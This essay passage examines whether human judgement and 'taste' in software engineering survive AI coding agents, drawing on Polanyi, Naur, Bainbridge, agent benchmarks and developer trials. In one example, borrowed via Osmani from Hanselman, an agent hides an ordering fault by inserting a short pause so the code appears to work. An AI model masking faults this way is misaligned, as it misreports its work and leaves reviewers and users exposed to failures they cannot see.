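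The lost reply is a textbook problem, though, and a good agent would probably handle it unprompted. A harder version depends on how one particular bank works. Suppose the program correctly reuses the same reference, but this bank stops recognizing references after 24 hours, and the service resends Saturday's unresolved refunds on Monday morning. The only person who knows about the 24-hour limit may be the engineer who spent a Monday last year recovering duplicate refunds. The critics' case is strongest for local facts like this one, which may not appear in any document an agent can open.

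### Knowledge that people can't fully write down

She could write down the 24-hour limit. But experts can't simply write down much of what they know, as the philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in *Tacit Knowing* (1962). "There are things that we know but cannot tell," he wrote. A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to explain how, and may believe a wrong explanation.

Polanyi's explanation is that a skilled person attends to the whole task and relies on its details without attending to them. A batsman who looks at his bat instead of the ball misses the stroke. People recognise one another in a similar way. The atomic spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice and recognised the man only when he saw a film of him walking about. An experienced engineer may likewise feel that something is wrong with a pull request before she can point to the line.

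People acquire this kind of knowledge through practice. Polanyi wrote that medical students can memorise symptoms from a textbook, but that the list is useless until they have learned to apply it at the bedside. A teacher's instructions always leave something that the pupil has to work out for herself. Polanyi accepted that close study could make some parts of a skill explicit, and that this helped in training, but a learner would still have to discover how to combine them. An engineer can therefore put some of her judgement into an agent's standing instructions, but probably not all of it.

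Agents may still be able to acquire tacit knowledge. Polanyi's argument concerns what people can put into words, but a language model learns from examples and can pick up patterns that nobody has described. Computers now recognise faces, one of Polanyi's own examples, in much the same way. Agents are at a disadvantage only where the examples are missing too, as they would be if the engineer had sorted out last year's refunds by phone and left no record.

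### A program as its builders' understanding

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur made a similar argument about software. He thought the main product of programming was the understanding programmers built along the way, and that the code and documentation were secondary. He called this understanding a "theory", a word he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has a theory in this sense can do a thing and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

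According to Naur, a programmer with a theory of her program goes beyond the documentation in three ways. She can say what each part of the program corresponds to in the world. She can explain why each part is the way it is. And when someone asks for a change, she can see which existing feature it resembles, and so where it belongs. For example, she might notice that booking a courier to collect a returned parcel has the same weakness as sending a refund, because the courier company's reply could get lost too, and the program would then book a second van.

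Naur supported this with cases that he or people he knew had experienced. In one, a group of programmers had built a compiler, and a second group wanted to extend it to a larger language. The second group had the annotated code, long written discussions of the design and the first group's personal advice. Even so, in several major cases it proposed patches that would have ruined the compiler's simple structure, and it overlooked facilities described at length in the documentation. The first group saw the problem immediately and suggested simple solutions that used the existing facilities. Other programmers later took over the compiler without the first group's help. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but so many additions had built up around it that it was no longer useful.

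Another case involved a 200,000-line system for monitoring factories. The producer's fault-finders had worked with it for years and relied almost entirely on their own knowledge and the annotated code. Customers' programmers received the documentation and full guidance but regularly got stuck on problems that the fault-finders solved easily.

These are anecdotes, and the original builders may just have been better programmers. But the compiler case suggests a good test for agents. Researchers could give an agent the code and documentation, ask for an extension, and see whether it uses the existing structure or adds patches. Naur believed that only human beings could hold a theory, because doing so depends on recognising similarities that nobody can reduce to criteria. Like Polanyi's, this argument counts against a machine that follows stated criteria, but not against one that learns from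 examples.

Naur also wrote that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up. It may keep running and producing useful results for years, and people notice the death only when they ask for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. New programmers keep a program alive by working closely with those who already understand it. Naur called it "strictly impossible" to recover a theory from documentation alone, which is too strong, since engineers do take over abandoned systems and learn enough to change them. He also called such revivals costly and unreliable, and recommended throwing the old code away and starting again. Agents make starting again much less work, but if an agent does the rewriting, no person gains a theory of the program from it.

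Some teams work hard to keep their theory. Willison reports that the developers of SQLite, a widely used database, do not accept code written by agents. They will look at a well-written pull request from an outsider as a proof of concept, then rewrite the change themselves.

### How supervisors lose their skills

Polanyi and Naur were interested in how people gain this kind of knowledge. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained how people could lose it through automation. She wrote mainly about industrial plants where a computer ran the process and a human operator watched for trouble. The designers had automated everything they could and left the operator with the rest, including emergencies.

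Bainbridge pointed out that skills deteriorate when people don't use them, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may now be an inexperienced one. The operator takes over only when something has gone wrong, which is when she needs more skill than usual. She may also lack a feel for the current state of the plant. Operators who ran a process by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel. Knowledge of how a plant behaves develops only through use and feedback. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

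She thought that monitoring itself was close to hopeless. After about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display on which little happens. And if a company installed the computer because it made better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good basis for judging which of the computer's decisions to reject.

Software engineers usually have more time than plant operators to work out what went wrong. This helps because Bainbridge's problems are worst under time pressure, and she noted that people who aren't rushed can be impressive problem solvers. The operators of a chemical plant can't always stop it safely, but an engineer can usually switch off refunds for an afternoon or go back to last week's release while she investigates. Doing so helps less when the software has to keep running or its mistakes are hard to reverse, as when customers have already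 spent money the bank needs to take back.

Lars Faye, a web developer, gives a current version of the argument in *Agentic Coding Is a Trap*. He says that only a skilled developer who thinks critically can find the problems in thousands of lines of generated code, and that using agents weakens those skills. He quotes Anthropic researchers, who call this the "paradox of supervision". Faye argues that earlier senior engineers could safely stop coding when they became managers because they had decades of practice, but that companies are now giving similar supervisory work to people who never had that practice. He also cites Sandor Nyako, a LinkedIn engineering director who asked his 50 engineers not to use the tools for tasks that require critical thinking.

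In *My AI workflow seems to be the opposite of what the industry is encouraging*, Faye (2026) reports that whenever he left the coding to AI, he felt his critical thinking weaken within a few days, and he seemed to have inherited the codebase instead of helping to create it. He now has the AI draft the plan, and he writes about half of the code himself. Self-reports like this are good evidence that developers feel less familiar with their programs, but they don't show how much ability anyone has lost or whether that loss led to worse decisions.

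Skill fade also comes in degrees. The Eclectic Light Company's *Last Week on My Mac* (2026) compares it with time away from work. People recover from a holiday almost at once, but after a year or two away they will probably need formal retraining. According to The New Atlantis' *Stack Underflow*, engineers with a decade or more of experience should keep their intuitions even if they write much less code. If so, companies might not notice the loss of skill until those engineers retire, as Bainbridge feared would happen in automated plants.

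### What a user can judge from outside

Engineers could lose the ability to judge how a program will fail, where its design will be hard to change, which requirement is wrong, and when to stop.

Someone who watches only outcomes can learn about a failure after it happens or by provoking it. For example, she can cut the network connection halfway through a refund without reading any code. But she needs some idea of which conditions to try, and knowing how programs work helps her think of them. In *The End of the Coder?*, Amy Ko, a professor at the University of Washington, describes expertise as deep knowledge of software's qualities and of how engineers achieve them through implementation.

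It is harder to judge from outside whether a design will be easy to change. Naur observed that programmers can usually make a given change in many correct ways, some of which extend the program's structure naturally while others are patches. If an agent records refunds by overwriting the original payments, the user notices only when a small request takes the agents two days instead of an hour, or when every repair breaks something else, and by then she may have two years of damaged payment records.

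She can do much better with requirements. A shop owner who tries the refund screen may see immediately that customers want to return one item and keep the rest of the order. But writing code used to expose mistakes that nobody had spotted in the plan. Faye finds that he can't think of every complication in advance, and that he often sees the need for a different approach only once a program is partly written. An engineer who codes the refund has to decide where the money comes from if the shop's balance is zero. If the instructions don't cover this, an agent may make an assumption, and the user may never learn there was a decision to make.

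Knowing when to stop can mean recognising that a program is good enough. A user can often see when more polish no longer improves it, but she is less able to tell when it does too much. Communications of the ACM's *The Last Solo Programmers* argues that typing code by hand encouraged restraint, because it made programmers consider what was really necessary. It adds that this restraint had already weakened in the 1990s, when programming tools began to generate standard code. Knowing when to stop can also mean giving up on an approach. If agents have failed three times to fix a bug, the fourth attempt may succeed, or the design may make success impossible. The number of failures gives the user a hint, but someone who understands the design could tell her whether another attempt might work.

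### Is an agent like a compiler?

Perhaps none of this will matter, because programmers have stopped reading code before. They once worked directly with machine instructions, which compilers now produce and hardly anyone reads. Hanselman (2026), in *Is the craft dead?*, likens the arrival of AI to the move from assembler, a notation close to machine instructions, to the higher-level language C. Faye concedes that many programmers were sceptical of the early language FORTRAN and feared it would introduce bugs.

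The comparison with compilers fails because an agent decides part of what the program does. The rules of C give each valid statement a definite meaning, so the source code determines what the machine instructions have to achieve. A compiler can choose the fastest way to add two numbers, but it can't add a rule that refunds expire after 90 days. An agent can add such a rule because a request like "Shops should be able to refund a customer" fits thousands of different programs. Faye makes a similar point, that making a description more ambiguous doesn't make it more abstract.

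Compilers are also normally deterministic, so the same source code and settings produce the same result every time. An agent may write two different programs for the same request. A company can largely avoid this problem by keeping the program it has tested instead of generating it again. But even an agent that always gave the same output would have to fill in whatever the request left out.

The difference in assurance is more serious. Programmers have tested popular compilers on enormous amounts of code, and researchers have proved mathematically that a few, such as CompCert for C, preserve the meaning of the programs they translate. Nobody can give the same guarantee for an agent working from an ordinary request, because the request has no exact meaning to preserve. An agent could instead prove that its code meets a precise specification, such as "the bank pays each refund at most once".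 That would be a great improvement, but a person or another agent would have to think of the requirement and describe the bank correctly, including its 24-hour limit.

Even after the arrival of compilers, some specialists still read machine code, including compiler writers and security researchers. If coding agents have the same effect, a small group of specialists will keep reading the code agents write, while most engineers will stop.

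### Answering for code that nobody fully understands

The engineer and writer Alex Ewerlöf, in *Coding is NOT solved* (2026), argues directly against the idea that engineering is now about taste. He regards code as a by-product of working out what a program should do. Agents have made code much cheaper to create, he says, but most of the cost of software lies in keeping it reliable, secure and maintainable. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, he insists that a person must answer for software that fails, since an AI system can't pay a fine or go to prison. He adds, "You cannot be responsible for what you don't understand."

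Engineers have always been responsible for things they didn't understand, so that claim can't be right if taken literally. They depend on compilers, libraries that strangers wrote, and systems they can't inspect, such as the bank's. In a large company, no single engineer understands the whole product.

Ewerlöf's position is more flexible than his slogan. He says people don't strictly need to read the code of personal tools, prototypes, throwaway automation whose results they can check, or software built as a weapon, where the risk falls on somebody else. For other software, he says the effort put into reading should depend on how much harm a failure could do, which varies with the number of users, how far a fault can spread, how well the system contains it and how soon someone notices. By that standard, an engineer could spend less time on the refund code if the service limited each shop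 to $500 of refunds a day and compared its records with the bank's every night. She can set up both without reading the code, but she has to realise they are needed.

Ewerlöf is less convincing when he says that coding will be one of the last areas for language models to take over, because computers reject faulty logic. The error messages computers produce when they do so have helped make agents good at coding, as he himself describes.

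More importantly, knowledge of a system used to be spread among people. Nobody understood all of it, but somebody had usually worked on each part, and colleagues knew whom to ask. If agents write every part and nobody reads the result, there may be no one to ask. In *Build to Last* (2025), Jeremy Howard of the AI teaching group fast.ai worries about a future in which no one understands how anything works.

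### Asking the agent to explain

People can ask an agent about the code. It can search 200,000 lines much faster than a new employee could read them, and people can ask it the same question as often as they need to. Saved sessions may also show why it chose one design over another, which human programmers often forget to write down. For many questions, this is better than what Naur's second group had, because a program's original builders eventually leave or forget.

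Florian Herrengt, whom Willison quoted in August 2026, describes how this can go wrong. A team is trying to fix a strange bug for the fourth time, and someone asks the person who worked on the feature where its data comes from. He doesn't know, so he asks Claude. It gives a long, confident answer, and neither of them can tell whether it is true.

Engineers who don't understand a program can still test an explanation of it. If Claude says that the data comes from a particular table, they can change a value in a copy of that table and see whether the screen changes. But they have to be suspicious enough to check. Osmani cites an experiment by Shaw and Nave in which 1,372 people used AI to answer questions. They accepted its wrong answers nearly 80% of the time, and their confidence rose while their accuracy fell below that of people without AI. The questions were general reasoning problems,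 so engineers checking their own systems may do better.

An agent's explanation also depends on what the engineer asks. An engineer who asks "How do refunds work?" may get an accurate answer that doesn't mention lost replies. If she asked for a list of everything that might go wrong, a good agent would probably include lost replies, but it would leave out the 24-hour limit if nobody had recorded it.

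### Which practice is worth keeping

Osmani says almost all of his own taste was a by-product of doing routine work thousands of times, including writing boilerplate (standard code that programs need again and again) and fixing bugs. Agents now do that work, so juniors have to acquire taste deliberately.

He borrows an example from Hanselman. Two parts of a program occasionally finish in the wrong order, and an agent hides the fault by inserting a short pause. A senior developer recognises the trick and explains it to a junior colleague. A junior who skips the code review releases the change, and the site later crashes.

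To replace the lost practice, Osmani suggests that juniors read far more code than they generate and write one sentence about every mistake an agent makes, so that patterns appear after a month. They should also build a few things by hand and study one system in depth, pushing it until it fails. Bainbridge similarly proposed that plant operators take manual control for a short period in each shift or practise on a simulator. She warned that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, but thought that operators could still learn general strategies. Engineers can practise more easily than plant operators because they can copy the payment service, break its connection to a pretend bank and see what happens.

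Some of the old practice isn't worth saving. In *Don't Outsource the Learning*, Osmani is happy to delegate boilerplate, code that connects other programs, and scripts that nobody will look at again. But boilerplate was part of the routine that he says gave him his taste. The repetition may have helped mainly by showing him the consequences of his choices. A developer whom Willison quoted in March 2026 says that understanding systems, working out baffling faults and designing for heavy use were always harder than typing. If those activities form judgement, a junior could let agents do the typing and still learn, as long as she investigates the faults herself. Faye is more pessimistic and thinks that reviewing code provides at most half of the learning, though he doesn't say where the figure comes from.

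Teams can also store lessons outside people's heads. In a reply to Faye, mpt.solutions' *Agentic Coding Isn't the Trap. Supervising From Your Head Is* (2026) recommends keeping them in tests, automatic checks and logs of past mistakes. Faye instead recommends that engineers stop using AI tools from time to time. The two approaches protect different things. A test for the 24-hour limit will keep working after the engineer who discovered the limit has left, but nobody will learn from it that the courier bookings have the same problem.

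People disagree about who is most at risk. Faye and Osmani worry about beginners. According to a passage Willison quotes, participants at an industry retreat in February 2026 thought AI helped juniors become useful sooner. They were more concerned about mid-level engineers who joined during the hiring boom and may never have learned the fundamentals.

### What needs evidence

The critics' case rests partly on logic. Two programs can behave identically in every trial a user runs and differently in the next, so outcomes alone can't guarantee that a program is sound. Somebody or something has to identify which further cases matter. Reading the code doesn't guarantee soundness either, since the refund code doesn't show that the bank discards references after 24 hours.

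Whoever holds this knowledge doesn't logically have to be a person. Whether agents can take over that role depends on how well they anticipate failures, extend existing designs and discover facts that nobody has written down, all of which researchers can test. Experiments can also measure whether programmers learn less when AI does the work, and how quickly experienced engineers lose their skills. Hiring records can show whether companies still give beginners a chance to learn.

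Even a real loss of judgement may be worth accepting. If the refund fault costs the company $50 a day, it loses about $18,000 a year, far less than an engineer's salary. The company might reasonably pay for the mistakes and stop reading the code. That would be a bad decision if a customer learned how to trigger the fault on purpose.

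## Tests of agents working alone: how far judgement can be automated

The "user with taste" has a lasting job only if agents remain worse than people at choosing what to do and judging the result. Agents are still worse in several tests, but until recently they were also worse at writing code, so we can't tell from today's gap whether they are unable to learn judgement or will just learn it later. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* raises the possibility that they will later learn "research taste", which includes choosing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. It points out that AI systems were also once bad at explaining jokes.

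Most of the tests concern AI research, because people want to know whether AI can improve itself. Researchers choosing their next experiment make some of the same decisions as engineers choosing their next change, though researchers rarely have to please a customer.

### How long a task can an agent finish?

The best-known measure of agents working alone is the time horizon, introduced in 2025 by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures or estimates how long human experts take to complete each of a set of software tasks, and then gives the tasks to an agent. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. One way to write such a curve is

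p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a human expert needs, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. We call h the 50% time horizon because p is one half when t equals h. If h is 40 hours and b is 1, the agent completes half of the tasks that take an expert 40 hours and 80% of those that take 10 hours. These hours measure the difficulty of the task, and the agent may finish much sooner.

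In January 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, guessed that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February with a horizon of about 12 hours. By March, Cotra had raised her guess to over 100 hours, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

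METR updated its measurements on 20 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities involved in AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. Citing a report in The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Cotra's first guess was therefore too low, and her second looks too high. Going from five hours to forty takes three doublings, or just under 11 months at that rate, so the figures are consistent, although METR changed the set of tasks in between.

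The growth rate is more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), reworked the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. The human times are especially weak for long tasks. At its January revision, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

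Equal multiples of human time can also add different amounts of difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), a statistical analysis of 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, found that tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes differ little in how hard they are for AI. Progress from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progress from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks.

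Longer tasks also leave some of the judgement to the agent. In a week of work on refunds, an agent makes dozens of decisions that the request didn't cover, such as whether refunds expire. Cotra argues that a team can usually split a month-long software project into smaller tasks, so if agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some of them might manage others and keep a project of any size moving. She doubts that this would fully work, because projects benefit when everyone has a feel for the whole that no list of tasks captures. Splitting up a six-month project cleanly enough to do without that feel might itself take two months. That feel is close to what Naur called the programmers' theory, but on Cotra's account a project without it only takes more work, and agents are cheap and persistent enough to write far more documentation than people would.

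### Tasks without an answer key

METR's November update also included tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments. The models did worse than people on these tasks. Faisal reports only that, but Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, says METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

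Even the harsher version is hard to interpret without a comparison, since most first ideas for an evaluation are probably not useful, whether a person or an agent has them. Still, the two tasks resemble the work the user with taste is supposed to keep, because designing an evaluation is a form of setting direction and scoring an argument is a form of judging outcomes. Kapoor, who predicted in an essay with Narayanan that engineers will keep making the decisions, told MIT Technology Review that the shortfall on open-ended tasks didn't surprise him.

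### Would the model have taken the better next step?

Anthropic tested a smaller kind of judgement, choosing what to do next during an investigation. It looked at sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. In 129 of them, it found a moment when the researcher took a detour before getting back on track. It showed various Claude models the work up to that moment and asked each what it would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model's next step was better than the researcher's.

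The best model from November 2025, Opus 4.5, won about 66 of the 129 moments (51%). In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview won about 83 (64%).

The test does not show that Claude reached human level in November and has since passed it, because Anthropic looked only at moments when the researcher chose badly. Suppose a researcher and a model are equally good, and each independently picks a sound next step 80% of the time. The model will still choose well in 80% of the moments when the researcher chose badly, so it will win at least 80% of the comparisons. If Anthropic had collected the model's mistakes instead, the researcher would have won by the same margin. Real mistakes are not independent, because some situations mislead everybody, and this would lower the model's score by an unknown amount. Anthropic itself says the test is not a like-for-like comparison.

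The moments can still serve as a fixed test for comparing models, and Claude improved on it by 13 percentage points in five months. With so few moments, chance could account for a good part of the change. The judge was also a version of Claude, and it may favour suggestions that resemble its own.

### Choosing experiments without seeing the code

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compares agents with people more directly. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight tasks in AI research, such as selecting data to train a language model on, and split each between two agents. The "Researcher", the model under test, describes experiments in words and interprets the results. The "Coder", always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the programs and runs them. They also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, to play the Researcher under the same conditions. The experts could not use AI to design experiments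 or interpret the results. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a single graphics processor, and the best human attempt at each task set the standard.

The main measure is how efficiently the Researcher uses that processor time. If the expert needs 20 hours of it to reach a certain score and a model needs 10, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

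*TasteVal* also reports less dramatic results. Judged only on the quality of the final result, ignoring processor time, models have improved steadily, doubling every 14.6 months with no recent acceleration. They were also worse than the experts at deciding whether a result meant anything. The strongest experts began by measuring how much scores varied by chance and later dismissed any improvement smaller than that, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. When Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of experiments before running them, recent models closed about half the gap between a naive guess and the best achievable accuracy. On the current trend, models would not close 90% of that gap until late 2030.

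The tasks also make progress unusually easy to see, because the Researcher can get a score for each attempt. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore made "messy" versions of four tasks that hid the scores and how they were calculated. The multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance. No human attempted the messy versions, so it is also unknown how much human performance would have dropped. Models tried to compensate for the missing scores by building their own tests, as a researcher would.

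None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a truly new component. Most combined or adjusted published methods. The experts' submissions contained no truly new components either, so this doesn't show a difference between people and models, at least on problems of this size.

*TasteVal* offers evidence about the user with taste, though it wasn't designed to. Its Researcher sets the direction and judges results without ever seeing the code, which is almost exactly the role forecast for that user. To find out whether not seeing the code was a handicap, Jaffe and Sherburn also let Opus 4.8 write the programs itself. Its multiplier was 0.84 working through the Coder and 0.80 working alone, a statistically negligible difference. So an agent could direct this work about as well without seeing the code as when writing it. But the programs were short-lived experiments,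 each scored at the end. Nobody had to maintain them for years, and nothing in them could fail silently, as a duplicate refund does.

What *TasteVal* leaves out is the choice of problem, which Jaffe and Sherburn count as a significant part of taste.

### Work that a client would pay for

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for. Human judges, rather than an automatic scorer, decide whether each result is at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, about twice the score of Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

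The rise matters because a test suite can't determine whether a client would accept a piece of work. If taste depended on something models can't learn, their scores on projects like these should have levelled off early.

However, the client still has to choose the project and write the brief, and someone has to tell the 41% of results that are good enough from the 59% that aren't. A client who can't tell them apart gains little from an agent that fails more often than it succeeds. If the success rate reached 99%, checking each result might no longer be worth her time, and she would only have to choose the project and write the brief.

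### Why delegated work looks harder than the tests

OpenAI publishes figures on how its own researchers use agents, and they look much less impressive than the time horizons. The writer and investor Ramez Naam compares the two in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He estimates that the METR trend implied an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours in September. That is 133 times his central estimate for real work at OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the one for Google (about 9 minutes). He adds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend predicts.

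The figures OpenAI published in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) confirm the gap but suggest that its size depends on the success rate required. Agents finished 46% of the delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The 50% horizon on this work is therefore around two or three hours. METR's figure of about a working week is roughly 15 to 20 times as long, which is a large difference but far smaller than a factor of 133.

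A single logistic curve fits both of OpenAI's numbers if b is a little over 0.5. That value makes the curve shallow, so the success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, but it is disappointing even on short ones. This suggests that many failures have little to do with task length. For example, an agent may have misunderstood the request or not known something that everyone on the team knows.

Naam's 26.7 hours is also probably too high. He inferred it from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, rather than taking it from METR's own measurements. If the 50% horizon is 40 hours and b is 1, the 80% horizon is 10 hours, and the gap shrinks from 133-fold to 50-fold.

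Naam lists three objections from critics in an addendum. One concerns his use of that index. Another is that some delegated tasks may be impossible, which could matter a great deal at the 80% level. Suppose one task in five can't succeed because the data doesn't exist or the idea is wrong. An agent that completed all the others would succeed exactly 80% of the time, and one more failure would leave it with no 80% horizon. Human researchers would fail at the same tasks, so a fair comparison needs their success rate too. The tasks in METR's tests, by contrast, are all designed to be possible.

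The third objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded in 76% of its staff's most open-ended coding sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. But a copy of Claude judged whether the sessions succeeded, people were available to help, and the figure isn't broken down by how long the tasks would take a person. Naam complains, fairly, that Anthropic hasn't published data as detailed as OpenAI's.

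His claim about slow growth has another problem. People delegate harder tasks as agents improve. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) describes this happening among its researchers in the months before September. The success rate can therefore stay flat even though the agents are getting better. Tasks that take the same time can also differ in how much their instructions leave out.

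Even so, Naam's main point holds. A company can't assume that an agent with a working-week horizon will finish a week of ordinary work. Benchmarks favour tasks with a clear description and a definite result. METR's original tasks averaged about 3.7 out of 16 on its scale of task messiness, and Jaffe and Sherburn rated their own at 7.5. For now, people do much of the preparation that is already built into benchmark tasks, by choosing tasks that can be done and explaining them fully.

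### When might AI researchers surpass people?

The boldest forecasters think human judgement won't be needed much longer. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, which is roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August 2026 the group's most bullish member, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expected it in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. One of their methods extends the recent growth in research taste in a straight line and gives a date of July or September 2027.

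The forecast changed mainly because of one report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can't check whether the redacted evidence supports such a large change.

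OpenAI's timetable is a little slower. In September OpenAI said it had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. It aimed to have an automated researcher by March 2028, and described that system as working under human supervision. For now, it said, people still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

*TasteVal* also points to earlier dates. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their doubling time into an AI Futures Project model, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It holds only if agents' ability to choose problems, a part of taste the study didn't measure, improves equally fast.

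A superhuman AI researcher wouldn't necessarily make human judgement worthless. The definition compares AI alone with people alone, so a company might prefer its agents to its entire research staff and still get better results by keeping ten people to argue with them. Anthropic argues that even if Claude never acquires good research taste, each person who sets directions will guide far more work than before. A company may then need only a few such people.

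### Which kind of taste goes first?

Agents have improved fastest where a computer can check their work. The main reason is reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model attempts a task many times, receives a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. The method needs many scores, so scoring has to be fast, inexpensive and hard to cheat. Running a program's tests can produce a score in seconds. The research group Epoch AI found that AI progress had recently accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

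Anthropic repeats a test with each new model in which Claude has to make a small AI training program run faster without breaking it. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Claude's average speedup was about 3 times in May 2025 and about 52 times in April 2026. In another experiment, Claude agents worked on how a weaker AI model could supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the measured gap in performance, compared with 23% for two researchers who spent about a week on it. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

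Agents can partly learn technical taste through this kind of training. Developers can see at once whether a program is fast or correct. They normally need years to discover whether its design is easy to change, but agents can shorten that time. A developer could have one agent build the refund feature, then give other agents twenty later requests and count how many they complete without breaking anything. If the first agent had overwritten the original payments, a request for last year's payment history would expose the mistake that afternoon. This training takes a lot of computing power, and it prepares agents only for the kinds of change that somebody thought to include.

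Models show signs of acquiring some technical taste. In late 2025, many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was harder to understand and build on than their own. By mid-2026, many thought it was about as good, though not all agreed. The company also found that an automated Claude review would have caught about a third of the bugs that its engineers had missed and that had caused past failures of its website. Judgement that depends on local facts, such as the bank's 24-hour limit, will be the last to be automated, because an agent can't learn those facts from a simulation that leaves them out.

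Feedback on product taste is slower and noisier. A company can learn in a day which wording on a refund button more people click, and an agent could soon be better than any designer at choices that small. Clicks can mislead, though, because a confusing screen may also reduce refunds and look like a success. The company decides only once whether to offer instant refunds at all. The effects appear over a year, mixed with those of prices, competitors and fraud, and nobody finds out what would have happened otherwise.

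Poor feedback will slow agents down, but people learn from it too. Few product managers launch more than a handful of products in a career, and many are confident for bad reasons. A model can study the records of thousands of launches, and people can rate its designs, much as the judges of the Remote Labor Index do. For now, people have better access to users. They can watch a shopkeeper struggle with the screen, ask what she was trying to do, and notice what she doesn't mention.

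The user with taste therefore gives up the kind of taste that agents are likely to master first, but slow feedback alone doesn't guarantee that people will keep the other kind. Some product decisions depend on what a person wants rather than on a prediction. If a shop owner wants to treat her customers generously even when it costs her money, an agent can tell her how much, but no amount of training would make it a better judge than she is of what she wants.

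## Experiments and surveys with developers who use agents

Randomised trials can measure how much a person adds by working with an agent, and what she learns or forgets while doing so. An agent's score when it works alone measures neither. In these trials, researchers randomly choose who may use AI, so that the groups differ in little else, and then compare the results. METR, which measures the time horizons of agents, has also run the best-known trials with developers.

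### Slower with AI, but convinced they were faster

METR's first trial ran from February to June 2025. METR paid 16 experienced open-source developers $150 an hour to work on their own projects. The developers described the tasks they planned to do, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI tools for each one. Across 246 tasks, METR (2025) found that work took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The confidence interval ran from 2% to 39%, so the slowdown was probably real but may have been slight.

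The developers believed AI had sped them up. METR (2026) later reported that they had overestimated AI's effect by 40 percentage points on average, which means they thought it had cut their time by about a fifth. Few people were better placed to judge, since they knew the projects well and had just done similar tasks with and without AI.

METR describes the result as a snapshot of early-2025 AI in one setting, which was probably a hard one for AI. These developers had what Naur called a theory of their programs, and they could easily spend more time correcting a tool that lacked one than it saved them in typing. A developer new to a project has less of an advantage over the tool.

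### The missing control group

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when more developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. It recruited 47 new developers and ten from the first trial, and gathered data on more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues explained why they didn't trust the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026).

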